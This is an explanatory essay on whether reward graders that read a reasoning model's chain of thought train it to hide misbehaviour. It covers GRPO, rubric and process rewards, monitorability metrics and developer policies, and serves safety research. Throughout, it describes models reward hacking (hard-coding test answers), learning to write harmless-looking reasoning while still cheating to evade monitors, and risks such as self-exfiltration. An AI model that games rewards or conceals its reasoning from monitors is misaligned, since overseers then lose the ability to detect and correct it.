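# Rubric graders and judge models that read a model's reasoning: do they teach it to hide misbehaviour?

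## What graders see, and why the reasoning is worth reading

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, known as the reasoning or chain of thought, before it produces a final output. The final output can be an answer, a program or a command to a computer. Developers read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, because a model that cheats at a task has often written down its plan first.

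Training can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Developers improve a reasoning model by letting it attempt many problems and rewarding the better attempts. A grader is any program or model whose score enters the reward. If a grader penalises misbehaviour that it finds in the reasoning, the model can learn to keep misbehaving but stop mentioning it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several earlier studies for this finding. But some graders read the reasoning for other purposes, such as checking that each step of a proof follows from the one before or rating the work as a whole, and were not built to look for misconduct. Researchers disagree about whether those graders carry the same risk, and about how much safer it is to use graders that never receive the reasoning. Much of the disagreement is about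 how training works, starting with what it does to text that no grader reads.

### How training reaches the reasoning

The studies of this question mostly use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A common version is group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of separate attempts at one problem, each with its own reasoning and final output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its first widely known reasoning model, describes groups of 16, and Yan and Hewitt used groups of 8. A grader scores every attempt, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is called that attempt's advantage.

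Suppose the problem is a coding exercise and two of eight attempts pass the tests. The passing attempts score 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25, and each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. (DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.43 here, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.) The method compares each attempt only with the others at the same problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run it with many attempts per prompt for this reason. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the exercise.

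In the last step, the program adjusts the model. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The program makes every token in an attempt with a positive advantage somewhat more likely in the same context, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage somewhat less likely. Practical versions also limit these changes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a cap on how far one update can shift the probabilities and a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

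"Every token" includes the reasoning. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the reward depends only on the final output, but the update formula sums over the whole sequence, including the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* likewise gives all the tokens of an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore affects the reasoning even when no grader reads it. Suppose one of the two passing attempts contains the remark that the tests check only three inputs, followed by a program that hard-codes those three answers. The update makes both the remark and the program more likely. If a failing attempt contains careful reasoning but ends in a typing error, the update makes both the reasoning and the error less likely.

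*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning in this kind of training to a model's internal activations, because nobody supervises it directly and training shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded final answer. This is no longer true when the grader reads the reasoning. Two attempts with identical final outputs, which must get the same score from a grader that receives only outputs, can then get different scores, and the wording of the reasoning can itself earn or lose reward.

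### The kinds of grader

Four kinds of grader come up again and again. They differ in what they take in and what they give back.

| Grader | Takes in | Gives back | Reads the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The final output, with a reference answer or a set of tests | Pass or fail, or a number | No |
| Process reward model | The problem, the steps so far and the current step | One score for each step | Yes, by design |
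| Rubric grader | The prompt, the response and a written list of weighted criteria | A verdict on each criterion, which a formula turns into one number | Only if the developer includes it in the response |
| Holistic judge | The prompt and the response | One overall score, or a preference between two responses | Only if the developer includes it in the response |

The simplest graders check outcomes. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a rule that compares the number in the model's answer box with the known solution. For programming contests, it describes a compiler that runs the model's code against prepared test cases.

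The word "outcome" can mislead, though, because a grader that judges the result may also read the reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes outcome reward models, which are trained models rather than fixed rules. Such a model gives the whole attempt a single score, but its input is the problem and the full chain of reasoning steps. It is therefore not an output-only grader, which would receive only the result.

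A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Each token's advantage then depends on the scores for its own step and later steps, rather than on one score for the whole attempt.

Rubric graders serve for work that has no answer key, such as medical advice or long research reports. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to score another model's work, goes through a list of criteria. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, the judge gets the original question, the finished report and one criterion at a time, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4 that the training program divides by 4. Other systems ask for a plain yes or no. The simplest way to combine the verdicts, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives it, is a weighted sum:

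reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s₁ is the judge's score on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and so on for all k criteria. Criteria that describe things a response should avoid get negative weights. Because rubrics vary in length, developers usually rescale the total. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides it by the sum of the positive weights and clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

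Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric gives 5 points for saying clearly when to seek emergency care, 3 for asking the baby's age, 2 for mentioning fluids, and −4 for recommending a needless test. A reply that asks the age and mentions fluids but omits the emergency advice scores (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. If it also recommends the needless test, it scores 0.1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead awards the 4 points whenever the response avoids the fault and divides by the total size of all the weights, so the same two replies score 9/14 (0.64) and 5/14 (0.36). This formula only shifts and rescales the scores from the first. Subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation undoes both changes, so the advantages are the same under either formula unless the cut-off at 0 or 1 changes a score.

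In a weighted sum, a high score on some criteria can make up for a low score on others. The reply above misses the one thing that matters and still gets half the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a small model on medical rubrics of this type raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The final scores came from a language model rather than a panel of doctors, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to noise. The result suggests that a grader can do harm even when its criteria are harmless.

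A holistic judge gives a single overall score, either without a list of criteria or without a formula for combining them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge gets all the criteria at once and weighs them internally to produce one score, so nobody can read off afterwards how much a given sentence contributed.

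The formulas for the last two kinds of grader refer to a response y, but the developer decides whether y includes the reasoning. (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran its models with reasoning mode switched off, so they had no reasoning to include.) *DeepSeek-R1* describes a single training run in which this choice differed between graders. The helpfulness grader received only the final summary, which DeepSeek said was to minimise interference with the reasoning. The safety grader received both the reasoning and the summary, so that it could find harmful content in either. A third component of the reward used a simple word count, but it also rewarded the model for how its reasoning read: it measured the share of words in the intended language, because the model tended to mix Chinese and English.

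### Graders and monitors

In principle, a misbehaviour monitor differs from a grader because its purpose is to find misconduct rather than produce a training signal. Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

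A monitor and a grader can be the same piece of software. A judge model prompted to look for misconduct is a monitor when its verdict goes to a human reviewer, and it is also a grader once its verdict enters the reward. The two roles differ in purpose, and it is an open question whether that affects what the model in training learns. It may not, because the training update uses only the score, not the developer's reasons for wanting it. But it might, because a grader designed to check algebra may give the same score whether or not the reasoning mentions a cheat, in which case the model gains nothing by leaving the cheat out.

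### Why developers read the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, make the fullest case for reading a model's reasoning. They give two reasons to expect the reasoning to show misbehaviour.

One reason to read a model's reasoning is that the model has to write some of it down to work through a long problem. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in on the next pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the gravest risks, such as a model copying itself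 out of its developer's control without being noticed, require planning about that long. They acknowledge that the model has to write down only some of its reasoning, which may not include the incriminating part, and that some dangerous actions take little thought.

The other reason is propensity, a model's tendency to write its thinking down even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues report reasoning that contains phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". They also list other uses for reading the reasoning, such as noticing when a model has recognised that it is being tested. They say nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on habit. The distinction matters here because a modest reward could train a habit away.

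The available measurements support reading the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every one, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one limited to actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. The tests covered models from late 2025, most of them OpenAI's own. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious. It treats this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, useful mainly against harms that require complex reasoning.

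OpenAI also offers an explanation of why the reasoning is so informative. An ordinary chatbot told to think step by step is still writing for an audience, so its steps have to be as polite and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model learns in training that its reasoning is private and that it won't be penalised for what it writes there. Korbak and colleagues make the related point that the reasoning may contain things that training punishes in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. Both arguments assume that no grader reads the reasoning. That assumption is false for the safety reward in *DeepSeek-R1* and, by definition, for any process reward model. Experiments are needed to find out whether the reasoning is still as informative when a grader reads it.

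### Monitorable, faithful, legible

Three words for the quality of reasoning sound interchangeable and are not.

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, usually some form of misbehaviour. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. When Yan and Hewitt replaced a weak monitor with a much stronger one and left the reasoning unchanged, their two monitorability scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

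Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects the process inside the model that produced the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it. Monitorability is a weaker requirement, because reasoning can leave out most of what went on inside the model and still mention the one fact a monitor needs.

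Legibility is narrower still: it means only that a person can read the text and follow it. Emmons and colleagues use a judge model to score legibility from 0 to 4, along with coverage, which measures whether the text contains all the steps someone would need to reach the same output. Reasoning in a foreign language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Five reasoning models they tested on hard problems all scored above 95% of the maximum on both measures.

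High legibility is only partly reassuring, because reasoning that is easy to follow can still give a reader the wrong expectation of the output. In one of Yan and Hewitt's tasks, the prompt set a word limit and training rewarded the model for exceeding it. The trained models wrote readable reasoning that was mostly about keeping within the limit, then produced answers up to three times too long. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores do not test whether the reasoning matches the output, or whether it holds up against a model that is trying to evade detection.

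Published papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions here. For example, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines monitorability partly in terms of faithfulness, but measures it by how well a monitor performs. A paper's measurements are a safer guide to what it found than its definitions.

### Putting a number on it

The usual measure is a score called g-mean², which Xiong and colleagues calculate as the product of two rates. The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving attempts that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of clean attempts that it leaves alone. (The name comes from the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. Squaring it gives the product back.)

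Yan and Hewitt trained models on deliberately faulty rewards, and the models learned to reward hack, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts on average. If it also cleared 95% of clean runs, a figure invented for this example, its score would be 0.18 × 0.95, or about 0.17. A perfect monitor scores 1.

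Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by giving every run the same verdict. A monitor that flags everything catches every hack but clears no clean run, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. A simple average would give both 0.5. A monitor that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25, so the 0.17 in the example is worse than guessing, even though that monitor's few alarms would be far more trustworthy than random ones.

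*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) shows the effect in real data. Models were nudged towards a certain behaviour, either openly or by implication, and a monitor tried to tell from the reasoning when a nudge had worked. In one setting, the monitor's detection rate was 11 points higher for open nudges, but the g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because the monitor also raised more false alarms.

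Some papers use a fuller version for experiments that compare a group of models or prompts with a control group. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets it out step by step. A model may sometimes show the suspicious behaviour even without the intervention under study, and the monitor can't fairly be expected to attribute those cases to the intervention, so it has to flag only the excess. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, one model hacked in 67% of attempts after training on the faulty reward, and its counterpart trained on the correct reward met the same definition of a hack in 15%. The excess is 52 points out of 67, so a monitor that flags 78% of the hacks gets the full detection score. This version also calculates the true negative rate separately for each group and uses the geometric mean of the two. On the same data, its result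 can differ noticeably from the simple product, so two published scores are comparable only if both the formula and the monitor match.

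## The case for keeping graders away from the reasoning

The strictest view is that no grader should receive the reasoning, whatever the developer wants the grader to measure. People who take this view still want monitors and human reviewers to read the reasoning. They object only to letting what a reader finds there change the reward. Their argument goes like this:

1. The reasoning is informative because training doesn't reward it for looking good.
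2. Any grader that reads the reasoning does reward it for looking good, by that grader's own standard, whatever the grader is for.
3. A model can satisfy such a grader by changing what it writes instead of what it does.
4. Developers would find it hard to detect the change afterwards.
5. So no grader should read the reasoning.

### Why unrewarded reasoning is informative

The first premise has two parts. OpenAI describes the reasoning as a private space, and it says that training in effect searches for whatever reasoning best helps the model reach a high-reward answer. A plan to hard-code the test answers can remain in the reasoning because it helps the model pass the tests, and a monitor can then find it.

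Useful reasoning need not be readable, though. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability mostly to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict human text and develops a strong habit of using words as people do. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results does not reward keeping that habit, and they cite older experiments in which models drifted away from legible English.

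The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest training runs and found that it rose early, then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and newer results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning looks like. It also reports that models can do more without written reasoning when their base models predict text better, or with some changes of architecture. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but it expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

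Some of this decline may already have happened. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes only one of the causes of decline. The rule's value therefore depends on how informative the reasoning would have stayed without it.

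### What a grader rewards when it reads the reasoning

The second premise is the boldest because it covers even graders not built to look for misconduct. Korbak and colleagues say developers might want the reasoning to be shorter, use valid steps, keep to a certain style or avoid offensive content. They think rewarding any of these qualities might make the reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.

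Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding exercise, and all eight pass by hard-coding the test answers. Four mention this in the reasoning and four don't. An output-only grader gives every attempt a 1, so the model learns nothing from them. The developer then adds a judge that rates the reasoning for clarity, and it takes off 0.2 when a remark about the tests interrupts the solution. The four attempts that mention the cheat now score 0.8, and the other four still score 1. The average is 0.9, so mentioning the cheat gives an attempt an advantage of −0.1 and leaving it out gives +0.1, which would train the model to leave it out.

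DeepSeek's version of the method divides these by the standard deviation, which is also 0.1 here, giving −1 and +1. A deduction of only 0.02 would give practically the same result, because the standard deviation would shrink along with it. So when all the attempts in a group tie on the task itself, even a slight preference in the judge becomes a full-sized training signal, and giving the judge a small weight in the reward does little to weaken that signal.

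The example assumes that the judge marks the remark down. Whether real graders have such preferences is a question for experiments.

The reasoning can influence the reward even if no grader reads it. Korbak and colleagues point out that if human raters see the reasoning while they compare answers, it may affect their ratings, and developers may then train a reward model on those ratings. The reasoning could thus affect the reward model indirectly, so a consistent rule would have to cover the raters too. Korbak and colleagues also worry about publishing the reasoning. Users could spot problems in it, but the developer would face pressure to train it to "look safe" for legal and reputational reasons. They do not recommend for or against publishing it.

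### Changing the words instead of the conduct

Training against an explicit misbehaviour monitor can lead a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continues to misbehave. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* confirmed this on open models, and Davies and Bearman conclude the same from earlier work. This is direct evidence that a model can satisfy a grader by changing its words. It also supports the claim that graders reward appearances, but only for graders meant to find misbehaviour. Graders with other purposes weren't tested, so a grader of proof steps could still be harmless.

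A model can learn to hide misbehaviour without intending to. Some attempts will omit the incriminating remark from the reasoning by chance. If those attempts score higher, each update makes the omission a little more likely, just as training strengthens any other habit.

However, the model has to be able to leave the text out without doing much worse at the task. If it needs a written step as working memory, it will fail the task without that step, and the lost task reward would outweigh what it gained from the grader. The third premise is therefore most plausible for things a model writes down out of habit, such as the remark that the tests check only three inputs. But a model might also keep a necessary step and word it more vaguely.

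Recent models may be better at this kind of rewriting. Davies and Bearman collect what developers report about controllability, a model's ability to deliberately reshape or obscure its reasoning. Earlier research suggested that models were bad at this. OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for reasoning length. Controllability tests measure what a model can do deliberately, so they are only indirect evidence of how training would gradually change it.

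### Telling silence from good behaviour

Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 attempts, and a monitor that reads its reasoning flags 32 of those 40. After more training, the monitor flags only 4 in 100 attempts. The model may now cheat only 5 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or it may still cheat 40 times, with the monitor catching 10%. The developer would naturally prefer to believe the first explanation, but the number of alarms is the same in both cases.

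To tell whether a model is cheating less or just hiding it, the developer needs a count of the cheating that doesn't depend on the reasoning. The developer can get one in a test environment built so that cheating leaves a trace in the output, but this is much harder in ordinary use, where nobody knows the true number. Davies and Bearman warn that monitorability could decline gradually, with no outward sign until monitoring fails.

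OpenAI noticed the decline in GPT-6 Astra, so developers can detect a large drop if they test for it. Finding the cause is harder. A new model usually differs from the last in architecture, pretraining and training data, and OpenAI found that each of these can affect its proxies for monitorability. A developer who suspected one grader would ideally retrain the same model without it, which is expensive at the largest scales.

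Misbehaviour may also be detectable without reading the reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, still caught most of the cheating after the reasoning had stopped revealing it. If that holds for larger models, the fourth premise is weaker for developers, who have access to the activations, which outsiders usually lack.

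### Who holds this view, and how firmly

Korbak and colleagues supply much of the argument for keeping graders away from the reasoning, but they don't recommend doing so in every case. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they also say that a developer could reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly. They add that a firm commitment to preserve the reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods. They say nobody yet knows which kinds of pressure are safe, or how much. They signed as individuals, so their recommendations don't bind their employers.

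OpenAI went further in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it offers guidelines for what the documentation should cover. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Another is that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. A grader that follows both has to penalise cheating based on what the model did, without seeing the reasoning that came before it.

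This is the clearest rule that a leading developer has stated, but OpenAI worded it as a "should", applied it only to reinforcement learning and expects the guidelines to change. OpenAI's own training has not always met that standard, because graders accidentally received the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, which gives it some chance of catching a problem that the rule failed to prevent.

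The disclosures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Davies and Bearman audited are mostly about measurement. Both companies report how legible the reasoning is and how well monitors perform with and without it, and Anthropic also reports scores for unfaithful reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that every developer should disclose, but none covers whether graders read the reasoning during training, so their audit can't establish whether either company has a rule like OpenAI's.

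### What the rule costs

The main drawback of keeping graders away from the reasoning is the loss of a training signal. If two attempts at a mathematics problem reach the correct answer, one by a valid argument and the other through two errors that happen to cancel, an output-only grader gives both the same score, so training reinforces the errors along with the argument. A grader that read the steps could tell them apart. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that grading the reasoning could help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to check, and might teach models to reason in safer ways.

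The rule is most uncomfortable when a monitor finds an explicit plan to cheat. The developer may read the plan but must not lower the reward because of it. The developer can instead repair the flaw in the task that made cheating possible. Korbak and colleagues note that even this puts some pressure on the reasoning, because developers who keep fixing the flaws that monitors reveal may, over many training runs, be selecting for cheating that doesn't show up in the reasoning.

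Another option is to use the monitor's verdict without putting it in the reward. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) add a separate set of parameters to the model. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, the training program uses that attempt to update only the added parameters, which the researchers delete after training. This prevented reward hacking in their experiments, including some hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. They used small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to say whether the method would recover much of the lost signal in a frontier model.

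Davies and Bearman think that most frontier developers value monitorability, but that competition may make each hesitate to accept the drawbacks of preserving it without assurance that its rivals will too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, expressed a similar fear during a public dispute about GPT-6 Astra, when TNW (2026) quoted him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

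### The objection that graders differ

Critics of the rule can agree that some graders reward silence about misbehaviour but argue that not all do. If a grader gives the same score whether or not the reasoning mentions a cheat, it puts no pressure on the model to leave the cheat out. A grader that gave higher scores for mentioning the cheat would encourage the model to disclose it.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training method of this last kind. It rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information:

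I(R; O) = H(O) − H(O | R)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the output O before reading the reasoning R, and H(O | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model hard-codes its program in half of its attempts and writes an honest one in the other half. A reader guessing which it did starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always reveals which, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the reasoning is equally bland in every attempt, the reader learns nothing and the mutual information is zero.

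Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to obfuscate its reasoning when trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method has a theoretical gap, since a private code could carry as much information about the output as plain English does. Still, the result is a counterexample to the second premise as its proponents state it, because the reward depends on the reasoning and the reasoning became more useful to monitors.

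This objection would not apply to a narrower rule that bars a grader from reading the reasoning only if a model can raise its score by leaving misbehaviour out. But a developer would have to test each grader for unintended preferences to enforce that rule, whereas it can enforce the blanket rule by not passing the reasoning to any grader.

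## The case for grading the reasoning

Training changes a model's reasoning whether or not a grader reads it, because the update covers every token. People who want to grade the reasoning can therefore argue that if graders see only the final answer, training will reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as much as sound reasoning.

Supporters of grading the reasoning argue that models learn more and make fewer mistakes when the reward depends on which steps were good. They also make a safety argument, that a model trained this way should end up reasoning in ways that people understand and approve of. Recent experiments support the performance argument fairly well. The safety argument is older and has been tested much less.

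### What an outcome reward misses

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often an outcome reward gives a step the wrong credit. They had a judge model mark every step in about 1,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Of the 388 solutions with the right answer, half contained at least one wrong step. In total, 18.2% of the steps in these solutions were wrong, and an outcome reward reinforces them. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and an outcome reward discourages them.

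The 49.9% figure is probably a little too high. The judge was instructed to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a flawless calculation from a wrong equation counts as a correct step. Such a step brings the solution no closer to the answer, though an exam marker might give a point for it.

Averaging over many attempts solves part of the problem. A step that helps will appear more often in successful attempts, so an outcome reward slowly comes to favour it. Averaging doesn't help when bad reasoning reliably reaches the right answer, as with a shortcut that happens to work on the training problems. More training then reinforces the shortcut.

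A model can also give a right answer that its own reasoning doesn't support. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers. In one example of the mismatch, a model worked out that a line next to a ruler was about 5 centimetres long and then answered 4. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, on problems with pictures. Before training, it answered 49.0% of the test problems correctly, including 3.8 percentage points from answers its reasoning didn't support. Training with outcome rewards alone raised its accuracy to 53.8%, but the unsupported part grew to 6.7 points. So about three fifths of the apparent improvement came from right answers that the reasoning didn't support.

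This is probably the best evidence against leaving the reasoning ungraded. Without grading, the reasoning can stop matching what the model does, as it did in Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task, and a monitor that reads it will then expect the wrong behaviour. An advocate of grading can say that the private space defended in the previous section is already deteriorating.

Outcome rewards also teach nothing when every attempt at a problem fails. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) argue for partial credit in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. A pass-or-fail check can give only two scores, but a rubric with five such checks can distinguish up to 32 combinations of passes and fails, so it can rank a half-finished attempt above a hopeless one. Their judge reads the question, the model's response, a weighted rubric and a source passage that the model never receives.

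They also argue that splitting a judgement into criteria reduces noise. If the judge's error on each criterion is independent and has variance τ², the variance of the total score is τ²/M, where

M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, M is 100/38, or about 2.6, so the total is noticeably less noisy than a single judgement. The calculation covers only independent errors. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's systematic errors don't average out. These errors matter most here, because a judge that consistently marks down certain remarks would teach a model to leave them out.

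### Where the safety argument came from

The idea that grading the process is safer than grading results predates today's reasoning models. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought set it out in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They wanted developers to build AI systems from steps that people can understand and to supervise those steps directly. Such systems could help with tasks like long-range forecasting, where nobody can check the result in time. They would also avoid the reward hacking that training on results encourages.

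In the systems they had in mind, each step did part of the work and passed its result to the next, so checking a step meant checking what the system did. A modern model's written reasoning doesn't have to work this way, because it can differ from the computation that produces the model's answer.

Two studies of mathematics then compared the approaches directly. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that outcome supervision produced about as many right answers as process supervision and needed fewer labels. But getting correct reasoning steps required either feedback on the process or a learned reward model that imitated that feedback. Among solutions with right answers, their best system cut the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

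Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When this model picked the best of many candidate solutions, it found a correct one for 78% of a sample of competition problems, more than a reward model trained on outcomes did. Lightman and colleagues also claimed that process supervision has a safety advantage, because it rewards a model for following reasoning that people have endorsed, which makes the reasoning more likely to be interpretable.

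Their experiment couldn't test that claim, though, because they used the process reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the solution-writing model against it, so the grading put no pressure on that model to change how it worded its reasoning.

The meaning of "endorsed by people" has also changed since then. Human step labels are expensive, and newer methods mostly replace them with a judge model and a rubric. Xie and colleagues compared their judge with two of the paper's authors on 664 rubric items. The judge agreed with the humans 89.3% of the time on whether a solution met a criterion, and 80.7% of the time on which step the criterion applied to. That agreement is decent, but the training reward now comes from a model that agrees with people most of the time.

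### Assigning credit to steps

A rubric alone doesn't solve the credit problem. If the training program adds up the criterion scores and gives the total to the whole attempt, good and bad steps still get the same advantage. Xie and colleagues' method, step-wise rubric rewards, links each criterion to one step.

It works on solutions that the model has divided under numbered headings. The judge reads the problem, the rubric, the whole solution, and the final answer extracted from it. For each criterion, the judge returns a yes or no and the number of the relevant step. The rubric has three kinds of criterion. Recommended steps share 0.8 points, known pitfalls share a penalty of 1 point, and bonuses for unusual insight share 1 point.

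One of their training problems is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Multiplying the two equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric gives 0.27 points for each of three recommended steps (multiply, expand, isolate the result) and lists dropping the 2 as a pitfall.

Suppose the model makes two attempts. Both multiply the equations in step 1. In step 2 one of them expands the product correctly and the other drops the 2, which leads it to answer 12. Ignoring the bonus, step 1 scores 0.27 in both attempts, while step 2 scores 0.27 in one and −1 in the other. The training program subtracts the average for each step number and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 0 for both first steps and +1 and −1 for the second steps. It then adds the ordinary outcome advantage:

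| | Outcome advantage | Step advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempt, step 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right attempt, step 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Wrong attempt, step 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong attempt, step 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The program now penalises the mistake twice as heavily as the good step before it, but it still penalises the good step. A correct step in a failed attempt gets a positive total only if it scores well above the same-numbered steps in the other attempts. The method therefore reduces the unfairness that Xie and colleagues measured but doesn't remove it. It also compares steps by number, even though step 2 of one solution may serve a different purpose from step 2 of another.

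The results fit the theory that assigning credit was the problem. Xie and colleagues sorted a set of olympiad problems by the length of the untrained model's responses. Their step-wise method beat rubrics that give one score to the whole response by 0.7 percentage points on the fifth of problems with the shortest responses, and by 13.4 points on the fifth with the longest.

Another of their experiments shows how readily a model changes its reasoning to suit a grader. When they left out the comparison across attempts, accuracy fell sharply and the model began to write its whole solution as a single step. When they trained with rubrics for the whole response, the average number of self-correction phrases per solution rose from 0.9 to 25.4 on a set of competition problems. With step-wise rubrics, it rose to 14.8. Xie and colleagues think the model had learned that visible effort scores well.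 They don't report a count for training on outcomes alone, so some of the increase may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Finding out what good reasoning looks like

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the grading criteria. They had it attempt each problem several times, sorted its attempts into right and wrong, and asked it to list what separated the two groups. The rubrics therefore reflect GPT-5's preferences, and Xie and colleagues warn that a valid but unusual proof may not fit the criteria.

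Jia and colleagues avoid the need for a stronger model to solve the problems by using the attempts of the model in training. Their method, AutoRubric, works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly on outcome rewards, then let it attempt each problem eight times.
2. Keep the attempts that reach the right answer. If there are more than three, give them to a text-only language model.
3. Have that model compare the attempts and list the correct steps they share. These become the criteria, about 3.5 per problem on average.
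4. During the main training run, have a judge mark which criteria each new attempt meets. The rubric score is the share it meets, and the reward is a weighted average of this score and the outcome.

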